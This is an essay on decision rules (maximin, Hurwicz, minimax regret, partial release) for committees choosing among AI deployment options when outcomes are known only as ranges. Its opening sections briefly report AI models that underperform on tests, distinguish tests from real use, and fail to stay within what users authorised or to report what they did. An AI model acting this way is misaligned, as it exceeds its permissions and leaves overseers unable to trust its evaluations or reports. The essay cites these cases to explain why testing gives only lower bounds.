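# How committees should choose among AI deployment options when consequences are known only as ranges

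## The decision a deployment committee faces

A deployment decision settles whether an AI developer makes a model available, to whom, and on what conditions. It can concern the model alone, a product that contains it, or an online service. The developer can withhold the model, open it to everyone, or choose an intermediate option, such as gradual release or access for vetted users only. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that different levels of risk may call for different intermediate options. The decision is rarely final, because a developer that finds the risk too high can add safeguards and assess the model again, and one that has already released a model can withdraw it.

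OpenAI faced such a choice in September 2026 and held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which the model was less likely than earlier ones to ease off when a task became difficult, but did not do well enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done.

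Several parties influence decisions like this one. The developer knows the most about the model, including its training data, the problems that came up during development, and its scores on internal tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that much of this information never reaches outsiders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, executives accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. Outside evaluators may also test the model, though their independence varies. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early "external" audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Governments set legal requirements, and OpenAI (2026) lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's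 code of practice for general-purpose AI among those relevant to its safety work.

A "committee" here is any group, inside or outside the developer, whose members' reports and votes settle the choice. Its members may have to rely on documents that other people prepared. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that time pressure and AI-generated paperwork can leave decision makers with a complete safety case but little understanding of it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting.

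### Why experts give ranges

The decision is difficult partly because a test can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but not that it is unable to. A failure shows only that the model did not complete the task with the testers' prompts, tools and budget. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states the general limit that evaluations can put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise describes current tests as insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Its example is a system that gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that some have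 underperformed on tests in experiments.

More testing raises the known minimum of what a model can do, but it doesn't establish a maximum. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for small trials in which people step in when an AI agent gets stuck on an obstacle such as a CAPTCHA, because what an agent manages under favourable conditions today may soon be commonplace. The paper also describes how tests can overstate a model's usefulness, since a model that always guesses can score higher on multiple-choice medical questions and be worse at supporting a clinician's decisions. The benefits of a release are therefore uncertain too, and the high end of a range may be no more reliable than the low end.

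A committee that knew a model's capabilities perfectly would still be uncertain how much harm it would cause, because harm also depends on who uses the model and what obstacles they face. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, therefore scores hazardous knowledge, resistance to misuse and the severity of harmful answers separately. A model may have the information needed to make a poison but refuse to give it, or refuse nearly every request but give usable instructions on the few it answers. Well-meaning users can come to harm too. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable models. Each deployment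 option also needs its own range of consequences, because the same model can have very different effects among a few hundred vetted users and among millions of strangers.

Insurers have records of past car crashes, but there are no comparable data on humans losing control of an advanced AI system. Ziosi and colleagues identify this as an obstacle to measuring that risk. Where data are sparse, risk managers instead question experts in a structured way, but the limits of that method for advanced AI have not been studied much.

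An expert pressed for a single number can always produce one, even when the honest answer is a wide range. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes "the lure of incredible certitude," in which researchers adopt assumptions much stronger than they can defend because audiences reward firm conclusions. Weaker assumptions usually yield only bounds, but people who disagree about much else can often accept those assumptions.

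### Probabilities, sets of probabilities and bare ranges

In decision theory, *risk* usually means that the decision maker knows the probabilities. A committee faces risk if it knows that a release will go badly with probability 0.2. More often, an expert cannot justify choosing 0.2 over 0.1 or 0.4, but would rule out 0.9. That expert has a *set of probabilities*, meaning all the probability distributions he or she considers plausible. A *range* gives less information, only the worst and best consequences an option might plausibly have and not how likely they are. Following the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg, Manski uses *ambiguity* for the position of someone who can list the possible states of the world but cannot credibly assign probabilities to them.

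A range of probabilities is easy to confuse with a range of consequences. In a medical example from Manski, data on three clinicians' patients place the probability of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If all the patients share the same true probability, it must lie in all three intervals, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. Combining the data narrows the range of probabilities but not the range of consequences for any one patient, who will still either live or die.

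Official formats can combine a range of probabilities and a range of consequences in one estimate. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice gives "X-Y%" by "X-Y EUR damage" as an example of how a developer might express a risk.

### Three options on one scale

Suppose that a committee can withhold a model, release it to some users first (staged release), or release it to all users at once (full release), and that it measures every consequence on one value scale. The numbers and calculations below are invented and do not describe any real model.

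| Option | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |
| Staged release | −10 | 40 |
| Full release | −80 | 100 |

Withholding the model is worth exactly 0 because it is the baseline. What society loses by going without the model appears only as gains in the other two rows.

The table doesn't show whether the options turn out well or badly together. The linked version of the example has two states of the world. Every option takes its low end in the bad state and its high end in the good state, perhaps because the outcome depends entirely on whether the model has a dangerous ability that the testers missed. Full release then beats staged release by 60 in the good state and loses to it by 70 in the bad state. Without the link, full release could lose by 120 (−80 against 40) or win by 110 (100 against −10). In Manski's own illustration with two medical treatments, the outcomes are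 not linked, so any value of one treatment can go with any value of the other. Real deployment options are probably partly linked, because the same hidden ability matters to both kinds of release, but a small group of vetted users may never try to exploit it.

None of the three options is *dominated*, meaning that no other option does at least as well in every state and better in some. Withholding is best in the bad state and full release is best in the good one, while staged release beats full release in the bad state and withholding in the good one. Decision theorists agree, as Manski notes, that dominated options should be eliminated, and the hard part is choosing among the ones that remain.

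The linked version also lets us illustrate the three kinds of knowledge with numbers. Let *p* be the probability of the bad state. The average value of full release is then 100 − 180*p*, and that of staged release is 40 − 50*p*. If the committee knows that *p* is 0.2, full release averages 64 and staged release 30, so a committee that goes by averages would choose full release. If the experts can say only that *p* lies between 0.2 and 0.6, full release averages anywhere from 64 down to −8, and staged release anywhere from 30 down to 10. Full release is better on average only when *p* is below about 0.46, and the experts can't say whether it is. With bare ranges, *p* could be anything from 0 to 1.

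Two experts with identical beliefs could report different ranges for full release. One might report "−8 to 64", meaning the plausible averages, and the other "−80 to 100", meaning the plausible outcomes. A committee that treats both as the same kind of range will see a disagreement that does not exist, and may well conclude that the first expert is more optimistic. From here on, a range always means a range of consequences.

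The low end of −80 also depends on what the experts thought to include, since it is only the worst outcome that somebody on the committee found plausible. Decision theory starts from a complete list of possible states, and Manski concedes that it does not deal with possibilities nobody has conceived of. That is a serious gap for a new kind of AI system.

### What the single scale leaves out

A score of 40 for staged release could mean 40 units of benefit to users and no harm to anyone, or 90 units of benefit to users and 50 units of harm to people who never used the model. The committee cannot tell which from the score alone. The difference matters because, as Bengio and colleagues stress, many potential harms of AI fall on third parties, which weakens a company's incentive to prevent them.

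It also combines different kinds of harm. Ziosi and colleagues list economic losses from cyberattacks, physical harm from weapons, loss of public trust, and violations of rights such as privacy. They find little guidance on how to add these up, or on whether one unacceptable risk is enough to reject a model. If everything is put on one scale, a large enough commercial benefit can outweigh any amount of discrimination. Adding can be a problem even before anyone assigns values. *FUSE* keeps its three measurements separate because they have different units and their sum would be meaningless.

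Somebody has to decide what a unit on the common value scale is worth. Manski wants society to set the scale and researchers to work out what might happen, but a developer's own committee may end up doing both. The scale makes the choice rules easy to compare. Barrett and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Catherine Elgin the idea of a "felicitous falsehood", a simplification that is true enough for the decision at hand. The common scale is true enough for studying how the rules behave. A committee would have to argue case by case whether it is true enough for deciding to release an actual model.

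### From private beliefs to a decision

A committee gets from its members' beliefs to a decision in four steps, though in practice it may run several of them together:

1. Each member reports a range for each option.
2. A pooling rule combines these into one range per option.
3. A choice rule turns the pooled ranges into a preferred option.
4. A voting rule fixes how many members must agree before the committee adopts an option.

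To *misreport* is to state a range, a signal (a piece of private evidence) or an opinion that differs from what one believes, in order to change the outcome or one's own reward. A sincere report is not a misreport, even if it is wrong or more pessimistic than everyone else's.

A member can misreport at each of the four steps. Suppose a committee's three members agree on the whole table except the low end of full release, which they put at −50, −80 and −110. The committee pools these estimates by averaging, which gives −80, the figure in the table. It then applies the midpoint rule, which scores each option halfway between its two ends. Withholding scores 0, staged release 15 and full release 10, so staged release wins. Now suppose the member whose estimate is −80 will receive a bonus if the committee chooses full release. This member thinks staged release is the better option, and the other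 two are honest throughout.

The simplest lie is to misreport the range. If the member reports a low end of −40, the pooled low end rises to about −67, and full release wins with a score of 16.7.

The member could instead report −80 truthfully but interfere with the pooling by telling the committee that the colleague who said −110 misread the evidence, while privately believing that colleague is as competent as anyone. If the committee drops that estimate, the remaining two average −65 and full release scores 17.5.

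If the choice rule is open to discussion, a member can lie about how cautious the committee should be. Suppose the committee asks each member how much weight the low end deserves and averages the answers. The other two members say 0.5. This member agrees with them but says 0.3, which lowers the average to 0.43. Full release now scores 22 and staged release about 18.

Suppose instead that the committee skips pooling and decides by majority vote, and each member is asked to vote for the option that scores best on his or her own ranges. The colleague who believes −50 scores full release at 25 and votes for it. The colleague who believes −110 scores it at −5 and votes for staged release. The member with the bonus casts the deciding vote for full release, despite scoring it at 10 and staged release at 15.

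## Rules that use only the worst and best cases

Before deciding how cautious to be, a committee can sometimes narrow its options by dropping dominated ones. Dominance as defined earlier (never worse, sometimes better) is *weak*. It is *strict* if the dominant option is better in every state. Neither kind eliminates any option in the running example.

When the committee has only ranges, it may be unable to tell that one option dominates another. Suppose the developer adds a safeguard that improves full release by 5 in both states, to −75 and 105. If the ranges are linked, the safeguarded version dominates the plain one. Without the link, the plain version might be worth 100 in a state where the safeguarded one is worth −75, so the committee can't compare them state by state. *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and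 Marquis, 2010) uses a case of this form to distinguish choice with a list of states from choice without one. The rules defined next still rank the safeguarded version higher, because both ends of its range are better.

### Four rules and three different choices

Write *L* for the low end of an option's range and *H* for its high end. *Maximin*, associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, scores an option by *L* alone, and *maximax* scores it by *H* alone. The midpoint rule, already used above, takes (*L* + *H*)/2. The *Hurwicz rule*, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, covers all three. It fixes a weight *a* between 0 and 1 and scores every option by

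*aL* + (1 − *a*)*H*.

A weight of 1 on the worst case gives maximin, 0 gives maximax and 0.5 gives the midpoint rule. Under each rule the committee chooses the option with the highest score.

| Rule | Withhold | Staged release | Full release | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (*a* = 1) | 0 | −10 | −80 | Withhold |
| Midpoint (*a* = 0.5) | 0 | 15 | 10 | Staged release |
| Maximax (*a* = 0) | 0 | 40 | 100 | Full release |

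For other weights, full release scores 100 − 180*a*, staged release scores 40 − 50*a* and withholding scores 0. Full release scores highest when *a* is below 6/13 (about 0.46), staged release when *a* is between 6/13 and 0.8, and withholding when *a* is above 0.8. Members who agree on every number in the table can therefore still disagree about what to do if they choose different weights.

These expressions are the same as the earlier ones for the options' average values, with *a* in place of the probability *p* of the bad state. In this example, a committee with a Hurwicz weight of 0.3 therefore acts like one that believes the bad state has a probability of 0.3. This equivalence arises because staged and full release both do worst in the same state. It may not hold in other cases, because the rule puts the weight *a* on each option's worst outcome, and those outcomes may occur in different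 states.

### Why the middle of the range drops out

All four rules ignore everything between the two ends, which looks like a waste of information. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proved that a completely ignorant decision maker who accepts a few mild-looking conditions has to ignore it. By complete ignorance, Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, mean that no prior information gives any state a special position. They do not even assume a fixed list of states. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates the theorem, whose conditions come to four:

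1. Adding or removing options does not change how the remaining ones compare.
2. The names of the states and options make no difference.
3. If two states give the same value as each other for every option, merging them into one state changes nothing.
4. If an option is among the best, so is any available option that does at least as well in every state.

A choice rule satisfies all four conditions if and only if it ranks options by their worst and best cases alone and never ranks an option below another whose worst and best cases are both no better.

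The result depends mostly on the third condition, which Maskin says captures the idea of complete ignorance more than any other. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a short proof that shows how. The version below uses the worst and best cases of full release, along with three invented options.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
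| X | −80 | −80 | 100 |
| Y | 100 | 100 | −80 |
| Z | −80 | 100 | 100 |

X is worth −80 in states 1 and 2 and 100 in state 3, while Y is worth 100 in states 1 and 2 and −80 in state 3. When the committee compares them, it can merge states 1 and 2, because each option has the same value in both. Each option is then worth −80 in one state and 100 in the other, so a committee that knows nothing about the states must treat them as equal. Z is worth −80, 100 and 100, which are Y's values in a different order, so Y and Z are equal too. X therefore ties with Z, although X goes badly in two states and Z in only one. An option worth −80, 20 and 100 also ties with both, because in every state it is at least as good as X and no better than Z. The tie holds if the 20 is replaced by any number from −80 to 100.

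The conclusion sounds absurd if the three states are about equally likely, but a completely ignorant committee cannot say that they are. The obvious alternative, giving every state the same probability (the principle of insufficient reason, or Laplace rule), makes the choice depend on how finely somebody has described the states. With one bad and one good state, staged release averages 15 and full release 10. If the committee splits the good state in two, according to whether the model turns out to be more useful in medicine or in education, and keeps all the values the same, the bad state's probability falls from a half to a third. Full release then averages 40 and staged release about 23, so the committee chooses full release even though it has learned nothing new about the model.

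Ben Larbi and colleagues prove a similar result for a decision maker who has no list of states, only a set of possible consequences for each option. This is closer to the position of a committee that has only a table of ranges. They assume two conditions. The first is that the best options remain best when others drop out. The second is that if everything one option might lead to is at least as good as everything another might lead to, adding the same extra consequence to both cannot reverse their order. For example, an option that might be worth −80 or 20 is at least as good as one worth −80 for certain. If 100 becomes a possible consequence of both, {−80, 20, 100} is at least as good as {−80, 100}. Similarly, a certain 100 is at least as good as {20, 100}, so adding −80 to both makes {−80, 100} at least as good as {−80, 20, 100}. The two options must therefore be equally good, so the 20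 again makes no difference.

Neither theorem singles out the Hurwicz rule. Luce and Raiffa (1957), in their textbook *Games and Decisions*, point out that Arrow and Hurwicz's conditions also allow a committee to use maximin and break ties by comparing best cases. The mathematician John Milnor found that the Hurwicz rule follows if three conditions are added: a strictly dominant option must win outright, tiny changes in value must not cause sudden reversals, and the unit and zero point of the value scale must not matter. These conditions still allow any weight from 0 to 1.

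Real committees are rarely completely ignorant. The experts in the earlier example could at least put the probability of the bad state between 0.2 and 0.6, so they had no reason to accept that X ties with Z. The theorems show what a committee can do when it has only ranges, and they don't justify ignoring better information.

### What each rule gives up

Z is better than X in state 2 and never worse, so Z weakly dominates X, but they tie. In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson proves an impossibility theorem that no rule can always rank a weakly dominant option above the one it dominates and also be transitive, indifferent to the labels of the states, unaffected by splitting a state into duplicates, and unaffected by extra options. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule fail on weak dominance. A committee can avoid this failure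 by striking out weakly dominated options first, as Luce and Raiffa suggest. Z then beats X, but each of them still ties with Y, so the ranking is no longer transitive.

The patch also doesn't help when neither option dominates. Suppose one version of staged release is worth −10, −5 and 40 in three states, and another is worth −12, 38 and 40. Every Hurwicz rule with a positive weight on the worst case ranks the first version higher, even though it is only 2 better in one state and is 43 worse in another. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) proposes a rule that sorts an option's values from worst to best and gives each position its own weight. With equal weights, the first version scores about 8 and the second 22. But under this rule, splitting a state into duplicates can again change the answer.

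Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compares decision rules by the properties they satisfy. Luce and Raiffa reproduce a later version of his comparison, with ten properties and four rules. The fourth rule is minimax regret, which minimises the largest possible shortfall from the best available option. All four rules satisfy six of the properties, including strict dominance and indifference to labels, but they differ on the other four.

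| Property | Equal probabilities | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new option does not reorder the old ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A bonus that every option receives in one state changes nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Duplicating a state changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tossing a coin between two tied options is no worse than either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

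No fifth rule could have a "Yes" in every row. Milnor proved that only the equal-probabilities rule has the first two properties along with a complete ranking, strict dominance and indifference to labels. That rule has a "No" in the third row.

The second row matters most to a deployment committee. Suppose that in the bad state a government would pay for security upgrades worth 20 to society, whatever the committee decides. In that state, withholding is now worth 20, staged release 10 and full release −60. The differences between the options are unchanged in both states. But the lowest value of staged release has risen to 10, while the lowest value of withholding is still 0, its value in the good state. A maximin committee switches from withholding to staged release because of a payment that its decision does not affect.

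### Maximin and the value of doing nothing

Withholding is the only option in the example with a known value, which gives it a large advantage under maximin. Manski (2024) shows how large this advantage can be in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*. A planner knows how well off people are under the status quo, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sees how many of them vote for a new policy. Everyone votes for whichever policy is better for them. Suppose the status quo gives everybody 0.5 and 90% vote for change. Under the new policy, those voters would end up between 0.5 and 1 and the other 10% between 0 and 0.5, so average welfare would be between 0.45 and 0.95. Maximin keeps the status quo because 0.45 is less than 0.5. It also keeps the status quo if 99% vote for change, since the low end is then 0.495. Manski proves that a maximin planner in this model keeps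 the status quo whatever the vote.

Suppose a committee can withhold a model, with a known outcome of 0, or release it in stages, with an outcome anywhere from −10 to 40. The maximin rule chooses the option with the best worst case, so a committee that follows it would withhold the model, even if new evidence raised the high end of staged release to 4,000. Only evidence that raised the low end above 0 could change its decision, and tests that cannot rule out a hidden ability will seldom provide that evidence.

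In a more extreme case from Luce and Raiffa, one option yields 0 or 100 depending on the state, and the other always yields 1. Maximin selects the certain 1, and would still do so if the 1 were 0.00001 and the 100 were a million. Critics accept such caution against an opponent who picks the state to do damage, but object that nature is not an opponent. This objection only partly applies to AI. Nobody chose whether the model has a dangerous ability that the testers missed, but if it has one, some users will deliberately look for it.

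The advantage of withholding disappears if doing nothing can also go wrong. Suppose withholding could cause a loss of up to 20, so that its range is −20 to 0. Users might turn to a less careful rival's model, for example, or people who defend computer networks might lack a tool that attackers already have. This range must include only losses compared with today, because the other rows already count forgone benefits. Maximin now compares worst cases of −20, −10 and −80 and selects staged release, as it would for any possible loss from withholding greater than 10.

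The Hurwicz rule is sensitive to the same entry. When withholding was worth 0, the committee withheld at any weight on the worst case above 0.8. If withholding can cost 5, the weight has to exceed about 0.89, and if it can cost 10 or more, no weight makes withholding the sole winner. Withholding may still be the right choice. Suppose it can cost 20, but only in the good state, so that in the bad state withholding is worth 0 and staged release −10. For a committee that is 90% sure of the bad state, withholding averages −2, staged release −5 and full release −62. The committee should withhold, but under every Hurwicz rule it would choose staged or full release, because both ends of the range for staged release are better than those for withholding.

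So much of the decision depends on how the committee describes doing nothing. A committee that uses maximin should examine the row for withholding as closely as the row for full release, and it should be suspicious of a 0 entered without justification.

### The case for maximin, and the Bayesian reply

Supporters of maximin can appeal to irreversibility, which is a good reason to value waiting but not quite a reason for maximin. A committee that withholds a model this month can release it next month, but one that releases it cannot undo a death or recall copies that strangers have downloaded. If permanent harm is worse than temporary harm, the −80 should already reflect that, and if waiting keeps better options open, the values in the row for withholding should include that benefit. A committee that adjusts the values for irreversibility and then also looks only at the low end of each range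 counts the same concern twice.

A formal argument favours maximin over the other Hurwicz rules. If the committee requires that tossing a coin between two tied options be no worse than choosing either, maximin is the only Hurwicz rule it can use. Luce and Raiffa find that requirement convincing. They add that Hurwicz might not have minded, since he began with maximin and introduced the weight to satisfy people who found it too pessimistic.

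The other argument concerns decisions made in steps. Giang (2012), in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, notes that the Hurwicz rule can be dynamically inconsistent. Option Z from the earlier table is worth −80 in state 1 and 100 in states 2 and 3, so its midpoint score is 10. Now suppose a test will first reveal whether the world is in state 3. If it is, Z is worth 100. If not, Z could be worth −80 or 100, which scores 10. The midpoint of 10 and 100 is 55. Z therefore scores 10 if the committee evaluates it all at once and 55 if it does so in two steps, while maximin gives −80 either way. Staged release is a decision in steps, so committees could easily run into this problem.

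The main argument for maximin is that nobody can defend a probability for the bad state. Bayesians reply that the committee should form one anyway. The statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had probabilities, and Luce and Raiffa describe a way to find them. The committee offers an expert a choice between a prize if the model turns out to have the hidden ability and the same prize with a known chance, then adjusts that chance until the expert doesn't care which offer to take. If this gives a probability of 0.3, full release averages 46 and staged release 25, so the committee releases the model to everyone. Bayesians can add that refusing to give a probability doesn't avoid the issue. In the linked example, withholding has the best average only if the bad state has a probability above 0.8, so a committee that withholds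 acts as though it believed the probability was that high.

An expert can always produce a number, whether or not anything supports it. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 0.3 but could as easily have said 0.5. Staged release overtakes full release at about 0.46, so the choice between them depends on a number the expert more or less made up. Luce and Raiffa concede that the probabilities people first give are usually inconsistent and may not even add up to 1. Assigning equal probabilities isn't neutral either, because those probabilities depend on how somebody divided up the states.

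A committee that rejects a single probability can still use more than the bare ranges. If experts put the probability of the bad state between 0.2 and 0.6, the committee can apply maximin to the probability-weighted averages instead of the outcomes. The worst average is −8 for full release, 10 for staged release and 0 for withholding, so this form of maximin selects staged release. Nobody has to choose a probability between 0.2 and 0.6 or treat the bad state as if it might be certain. This method is better than maximin on the bare ranges when experts can defend even rough bounds on a probability. If they can't, the Bayesian's number is only a guess, and the committee has to decide openly how cautious to be.

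### Who should set the weight

Luce and Raiffa suggest finding a person's Hurwicz weight by asking what certain amount they would consider just as good as a gamble that pays either 0 or 1 with unknown odds. Someone who answers 3/8 puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case.

On the committee's scale, full release is a gamble between −80 and 100, and a member who puts weight *a* on the worst case considers it equal to a certain 100 − 180*a*. That is a certain gain of about 17 at a weight of 6/13, where the choice changes from full to staged release, and a certain loss of 44 at 0.8, where the committee starts to withhold. A member who wants a weight above 0.8 should therefore be willing to accept a certain loss of 44 to avoid the gamble. Some people would be if the −80 included deaths among people who never agreed to the risk, but others will realise that they had not meant to be so cautious.

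Choosing the weight means deciding how much risk is acceptable and on whose behalf. Expertise in language models does not qualify anyone to make that decision. The developer is a poor choice too, because it receives much of the gain in the best case while other people bear much of the harm in the worst case. A body that answers to those people should set the weight, such as a regulator or a board with members from outside the company. It could first put the question about the gamble to a sample of the public.

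The committee should also fix the weight before anyone sees the ranges. Once members have seen them, they can work out that a weight of 0.45 leads to full release and 0.47 to staged release, and the debate about how cautious to be becomes a debate about how to release this particular model. The committee also needs to know how the experts arrived at their low ends. If the experts already lowered them to be safe, a high weight adds further caution that nobody chose.

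A committee that cannot agree on a rule can apply several and compare the options by majority, but this does not always produce a winner. It does in the running example, where staged release beats each of the other options under two of the three rules in the first table. Luce and Raiffa give an example where it fails. Across three states, their first option is worth 2, 12 and −3, the second 5, 5 and −1, and the third 0, 10 and −2. They apply maximin, the Hurwicz rule with a weight of 3/4 on the worst case, and equal probabilities. Two of the three rules rank the first option above the second, two rank the second above the third, and two rank the third above the first, so whichever option the committee adopts, two of the rules rank another above it.

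## Minimax regret and partial release

A committee that uses maximin treats a loss of 10 the same way whether or not another option would have avoided it. Minimax regret counts only the avoidable part of a loss. An option's *regret* in a given state is the value of the best option available in that state minus the option's own value. The committee finds each option's largest regret across all states and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2018) trace the rule to Jürg Niehans and Leonard Savage.

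### The same ranges, two different choices

In the linked version of the example, the best available value is 0 in the bad state and 100 in the good state. An option's regret in each state is the best available value minus the option's own value.

| Option | Regret in bad state | Regret in good state | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Staged release | 10 | 60 | 60 |
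| Full release | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Staged release has the smallest maximum regret, although it is not the best option in either state. The government payment worth 20 in the bad state moved a maximin committee from withholding to staged release, but it doesn't affect the choice here because it raises the payoffs of all three options equally, leaving every regret the same.

Now suppose that any value in one range can occur with any value in another.

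| Option | Combination that causes the largest regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Full release would have been worth 100 | 100 |
| Staged release | Staged release is worth −10, full release would have been worth 100 | 110 |
| Full release | Full release is worth −80, staged release would have been worth 40 | 120 |

Withholding now has the smallest maximum regret. The two calculations use the same ranges and differ only in which combinations of values can occur. A table of ranges doesn't show which combinations are possible, so a committee needs that information before it can use minimax regret.

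The switch to withholding depends on one combination, in which staged release is worth −10 and full release would have been worth 100. If the committee rules that out but still allows the opposite one, where vetted users do well and strangers cause a disaster, the largest regrets are 100 for withholding, 60 for staged release and 120 for full release, so staged release wins again. It is harder to imagine a staged release going badly when a full release would have gone well, but this could happen if a hacking tool leaked from the vetted group to criminals while most network defenders still had no access to it. Withholding beats staged release only if full release could be worth more than 90 when staged release is at its worst. The committee can ask its experts whether that is possible, which is an easier question than how the options are linked in general.

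Assuming that any value in one option's range can occur with any value in another's can produce nonsensical choices, even though it looks cautious. Suppose the only options are withholding and staged release. Their largest regrets are 40 and 10, so the committee chooses staged release. Somebody then adds a second version of staged release that is identical except for slightly higher running costs, and is worth −12 to 38. If the committee treats the two versions as unlinked, the original could be worth −10 when the copy is worth 38, a regret of 48. Withholding still has a largest regret of 40, so it now wins. But the two versions would succeed or fail together, and once the committee accounts for this, adding the copy doesn't change its choice. Experts should therefore describe scenarios and value every option in each one, instead of giving a separate range for each option.

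If experts can put bounds on the probability of the bad state, the committee can use a rule described by Halpern and Leung. It multiplies each of an option's regrets by the probability of its state, adds up the results, and takes the largest total that any plausible probability gives. With probabilities from 0.2 to 0.6, that total is 80 for withholding, 50 for staged release and 48 for full release. Full release narrowly wins with the lowest total, whereas maximin applied to the averages selected staged release. If the experts had set the upper bound at 0.65 instead of 0.6, full release's total would have been 52 and staged release would have won. Halpern and Leung object to this kind of sharp boundary between probabilities that count fully and those that don't count at all.

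### What else is on the list

In the unlinked example, the committee withholds the model. Suppose a regulator then forbids full release, so the committee removes that option. The largest regrets fall to 40 for withholding and 10 for staged release, and the committee now chooses staged release. Removing full release changed the decision even though the committee would not have chosen it.

When only two options are compared and their ranges are unlinked, minimax regret always selects the one with the higher midpoint. This follows from rearranging the condition Manski gives for that case. Staged release (midpoint 15) therefore beats full release (10), and both beat withholding (0). Yet minimax regret selects withholding when all three options are considered together.

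This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that adding an option should not change how the existing ones rank. It is the only property in Milnor's comparison that minimax regret lacks, and linking the ranges doesn't restore it. Suppose someone proposes publishing the model with its safeguards removed, which would be worth −200 in the bad state and 180 in the good one. The committee would reject this option because its largest regret, 200, is higher than any other option's. But the best value in the good state is now 180, so the largest regrets of withholding, staged release and full release become 180, 140 and 80. The committee switches from staged to full release because of a proposal it rejects. Whoever draws up the list can therefore influence the decision, and so can any member willing to exaggerate the high end of an option that nobody will adopt.

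The economist Jörg Stoye found a set of conditions that only minimax regret satisfies, and *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) restates them. His setting allows lotteries between options. For any given list of options, the ranking must be complete and transitive, and an option that does at least as well as another in every state must rank at least as high. No state may count as more likely than another. Mixing every option with the same extra lottery must not change their order, and a lottery between two tied options must rank at least as high as either. The condition that matters most here is a weaker form of independence, under which adding or removing an option may reorder the others only if that option is strictly best in some state. The set also includes a few technical conditions.

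The weaker condition still gives some protection. Gulko and Leung describe an experiment in which 36% of people offered six dollars or a good pen took the pen. In a second group, who were also offered an ugly pen, 46% took the good one. Adding a plainly inferior option cannot influence a minimax-regret committee that has valued every option state by state, because such an option is never the best in any state. The proposal to publish without safeguards does affect the committee's choice, because it would be best in the good state. Gulko and Leung also show that replacing this one condition with its mirror image, which concerns options that are never strictly worst, gives a different rule, which maximises the margin over the worst option. They consider that rule about as reasonable as minimax regret.

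Defenders of minimax regret reply that regret should depend on which options were available. A committee loses nothing by not choosing an illegal option, so a ban on full release changes what it loses by withholding. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, values the rule because an option whose maximum regret is small is close to the best in every state. He also regards theorems about axioms as ways to interpret choices, not as prescriptions for making them. On that view, an axiom violation is not a strong objection to the rule.

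The defence is convincing for a regulator's ban but much less so for a proposal that no member would vote for. A committee that uses minimax regret should settle its list of options before anyone calculates regrets, and should include only options that it could adopt and that at least one member would defend.

### Dividing the users

Manski has also used minimax regret to argue that a planner who cannot tell which of two treatments is better should often give one to some people and the other to the rest. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) imagines a disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who goes untreated. There are two treatments, only one of which works, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment will save everyone or no one, while one that gives each treatment to half the population will certainly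 save half. Manski thinks people can reasonably argue for either policy. The case for dividing becomes much stronger if a second wave of infection is coming, because the first wave shows which treatment works and every later patient survives.

The same reasoning applies to a choice between withholding a model and releasing it to everyone. Suppose the committee releases it to a randomly chosen share *d* of users, and that gains and losses are both proportional to *d*. In the good state its regret is 100(1 − *d*), because some people go without a useful model. In the bad state its regret is 80*d*. Increasing *d* lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

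100(1 − *d*) = 80*d*, which gives *d* = 100/180 = 5/9.

The committee releases the model to 5/9 of users, and its regret is about 44 in either state. If it must treat everyone alike, the lowest maximum regret it can achieve is 80, from full release. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that, in general, splitting people between two options limits maximum regret to the product of the options' largest possible losses divided by their sum, while an all-or-nothing choice leaves it at the smaller of those two losses.

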